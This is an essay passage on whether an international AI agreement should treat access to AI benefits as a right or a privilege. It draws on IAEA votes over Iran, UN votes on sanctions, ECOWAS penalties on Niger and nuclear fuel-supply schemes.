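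Opinion can depend on how the enforcer behaves. MP-IDSA, for example, accepts that Iran enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs, but it calls the attack on a treaty member engaged in diplomacy a "dangerous precedent". An Indian official who agreed with both judgements could reasonably have abstained in June 2025 and again in September 2026, as India did.

### Sanctions that no common body approved

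The UN General Assembly's votes on "unilateral coercive measures" show how governments react to a different kind of suspension, sanctions that one state or a group of states imposes without the Security Council. In 2012 the Assembly condemned these measures on human-rights grounds by 128 votes to 54, with 4 abstentions (United Nations, *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures*, 2012). In June 2025 it created an annual day against them by 116 votes to 51, with 6 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*).

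A separate resolution concerns economic coercion of developing countries. In 2015 it passed by 131 votes to 2 (Israel and the United States), with 49 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 48 Texts in Total*. In November 2025 a committee approved the latest version, which Iraq put forward for the Group of 77, by 123 votes to 15, with 39 abstentions, according to the UN's official tally. Opposition has grown, probably because some Western governments that used to abstain now vote against the text, but most developing countries still support it.

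In the June 2025 debate, speakers objected mainly to the harm sanctions do and to how governments impose them. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, said sanctions restrict access to food, medicines and vaccines. Gabon, for the African Group, complained that they cut African countries off from tools, partnerships and finance. Malaysia, for a group of south-east Asian states, said governments often impose them without multilateral consultation. The Assembly asked states to refrain only from measures "not in accordance with international law" and the UN Charter, so its request does not cover Security Council sanctions.

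This fits the procedure hypothesis, since the same kind of restriction is more acceptable when a common body approves it. It also counts against the idea that avoiding the word "right" would solve the problem. No universal treaty gives countries an inalienable right to trade with the United States, yet more than a hundred governments condemn Washington for withdrawing trade. The Venezuelan foreign minister nonetheless said that sanctions infringed states' "sovereign and inalienable rights" to choose their economic system.

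A government can still see the withdrawal of a privilege as illegitimate when it follows the agreed terms. The European Union lets the poorest countries export almost everything to it duty-free, as long as they do not seriously and systematically violate basic human and labour rights. In February 2020 the European Commission decided to withdraw this benefit from about a fifth of Cambodia's exports. Cambodia's government accused it of double standards. The European Parliament approved a trade agreement with Vietnam the same day, although Vietnam also jails government critics.

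### When developing countries do the suspending

Canada told the June 2025 meeting that several supporters of the resolution impose sanctions of their own. This was a reasonable point, because governments in the Global South suspend one another fairly often, under rules they wrote themselves. The African Union bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from its activities, and has applied this rule to Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Sudan, among others.

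West Africa also shows that a state can join a bloc and still reject its penalties as illegitimate. After soldiers seized power in Niger in July 2023, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) closed borders with the country and froze its assets, and Nigeria cut off much of its electricity. Niger was a member of ECOWAS, and the governments imposing the penalties were its African neighbours. Even so, in January 2024 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso denounced the bloc's sanctions as illegal and illegitimate and announced that they were leaving. ECOWAS lifted most of the measures against Niger the following month, but the three countries left a year later.

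Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS but not the African Union, which had suspended them without cutting off trade or power. The two cases differed in other ways, including ECOWAS's threat to invade Niger, so the comparison at best suggests that governments' reactions to a suspension depend on how severe it is and whom it hurts. An AI agreement that took away a vote or a seat would probably provoke less anger than one that shut down services ordinary people relied on.

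### The fuel offer of 2004

The best evidence for the label hypothesis is the reaction to President Bush's offer of reactor fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Most of the countries offered this deal had no enrichment plant and no plan to build one, so in practice they would have received fuel for giving up something they did not use.

Goodman recalls that some of them instead suspected an attempt to take away a right. Psychologists have found that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, and this may be true even of a right they hold only on paper.

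However, the plan also let countries with working plants keep them, so a government could reject it simply for being unequal. A later scheme partly separates the two explanations. In December 2010 the IAEA's board voted 28 to 0, with 6 abstentions, to approve a bank of low-enriched uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had promoted the bank with $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. A state whose fuel supply fails for political reasons can buy from the bank if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the board is not considering a safeguards problem with it. The state does not have to renounce anything, and the board stated that members would keep their rights to develop their own fuel production.

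The fuel bank left the existing inequality in place, since it gave nobody an enrichment plant, and it attached conditions to its fuel. It differed from Bush's plan mainly in that governments could accept the fuel without signing away a right. The IAEA would also run the bank, whereas Bush's plan relied on the exporters, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of letting governments keep that right. Suspicion also lasted for years. In November 2009 eight developing countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against a similar Russian fuel reserve, although it did not require them to give up any right.

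### The countries that accepted the condition

In 2008 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory, a restriction that others had refused. It made this promise binding in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. It now has four South Korean-built reactors, which supply about a quarter of its electricity.

To guard against unequal treatment, the UAE could also ask to renegotiate if Washington later gave another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East better terms. The Iran deal raised this concern in 2015 by allowing Iran to keep enriching uranium. Ed Royce, then chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the UAE no longer felt bound by the agreement. The UAE's embassy said the government's official position had not changed, and the country has not built an enrichment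 plant.

In 2026 the UAE Mission to the UN still called the right to peaceful nuclear energy inalienable. It offered the UAE's programme as a "practical model" and formally objected when Iran became a vice-president of the review conference. A formal entitlement evidently does not stop a government from accepting a strict condition or condemning another government that breaks the rules. The UAE could present its renunciation as its own decision that left the general right intact.

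Few other countries have followed the UAE in promising not to enrich uranium. Jordan, another American partner without an enrichment plant, resisted the same promise. Khaled Toukan, who led its atomic energy programme, objected in 2010 to restrictions that went beyond the NPT and applied to one country or region at a time. Vietnam made only a non-binding statement, in its agreement with the United States, that it does not intend to enrich. The UAE is also much richer than most developing countries and depends on American protection, so it had unusual reasons to agree.

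### What surveys can add

Votes and speeches show what governments do in public. Surveys and experiments can vary one thing at a time, but few are relevant. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), by Morteza Dehghani, Scott Atran and colleagues, is the closest to the label hypothesis. In it, Iranians judged possible deals. A small but politically significant minority treated nuclear energy as a sacred value, something not to be traded for money. Adding material rewards or punishments to a deal made these people angrier and more disapproving of it. The study did not find this reaction for nuclear weapons.

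In that last result, the anger was about the technology that Iran's government had spent years calling a right. The experiment suggests that a conditional offer can make matters worse once part of the public sees the benefit as already theirs. It cannot show that calling the technology a right caused the anger, because national pride or resentment of American pressure might have produced the same reaction.

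A more general experiment supports the procedure hypothesis. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, reports a survey experiment that varied descriptions of international organisations in four countries in different parts of the world. Both how an organisation made decisions and the results it achieved affected people's confidence in it. The experiment did not involve suspending anyone.

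No well-known survey has asked people or officials in developing countries how they would judge the suspension of AI benefits. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by giving respondents in Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia the Kestria story and randomly varying two details: whether access was called a right or a privilege in the agreement, and whether a board or a single supplier cut it off. If the label hypothesis is right, the wording would affect opinion more than who cut off access. Officials would be better respondents than the public, but much harder to recruit.

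### What this means for the three wordings

Under a bare inalienable right, each supplier would decide for itself whether to suspend Kestria. Developing countries would probably condemn a suspension as another unilateral measure, mainly because no judge had ruled on it, and they could cite the word "inalienable" in support. Under a privilege, a supplier would be legally free to stop supplying Kestria, but the votes on sanctions suggest that governments would object in much the same terms.

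A right with stated duties and a Board would probably do better, but the IAEA's record suggests that only about a quarter to three-fifths of developing countries would vote to suspend a clear violator, while most of the rest would abstain and a few would object. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on the voting rule. If the clause required two-thirds of votes cast, all four votes in the table would have passed easily. If it required two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 vote would have passed, and the September 2026 vote would have failed by one vote.

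The membership of the IAEA's board would also be a source of dispute. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of argument over its seats, much of it led by developing countries. The board has grown from 23 members to 35, but an amendment agreed in 1999 to enlarge it further has still not taken effect. In September 2026, 12 member states belonged to no regional group and so could not sit on the board. Governments that accept a finding against Iran may still think that too few countries like theirs took part in it. A two-member council for AI would invite the same complaint from the start.

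### Whether rights language costs more than it gains

Some people who favour strict safety rules would conclude that an AI agreement should avoid rights language. They argue that it gives enforcers a reputation for taking away what belongs to others and attracts few members who would not have joined anyway.

The nuclear evidence supports part of this. Iran has used the word "inalienable" to explain its refusals for more than twenty years, and countries with no interest in a bomb were also suspicious of Bush's offer. But claims of an inalienable right have never stopped the IAEA's board or the Security Council from acting. Enforcers have faced longer arguments and harder negotiations with the suspected state because of these claims, and perhaps some of the abstentions.

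The gain is harder to measure, since nobody knows how many countries joined the NPT because of Article IV. Mexico, Italy and Nigeria valued its promise enough to negotiate for months, but they fought mostly over the duty to share technology, and the word "inalienable" appears to have mattered less to them. On AI, the Group of 77 did not even ask for a "right" in Geneva, so leaving out "inalienable" would probably deter few members for now.

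A drafter worried about enforcement would take less risk by dropping the word "inalienable" than by leaving out the right itself. If a right is conditional on stated duties, the enforcer must show a breach and hear the accused. An enforcer that wants the votes of Brazil, India or South Africa would need to do both anyway, so the promise adds little burden. A right also protects the recipient from losing access over an unrelated quarrel, which a privilege would not do.
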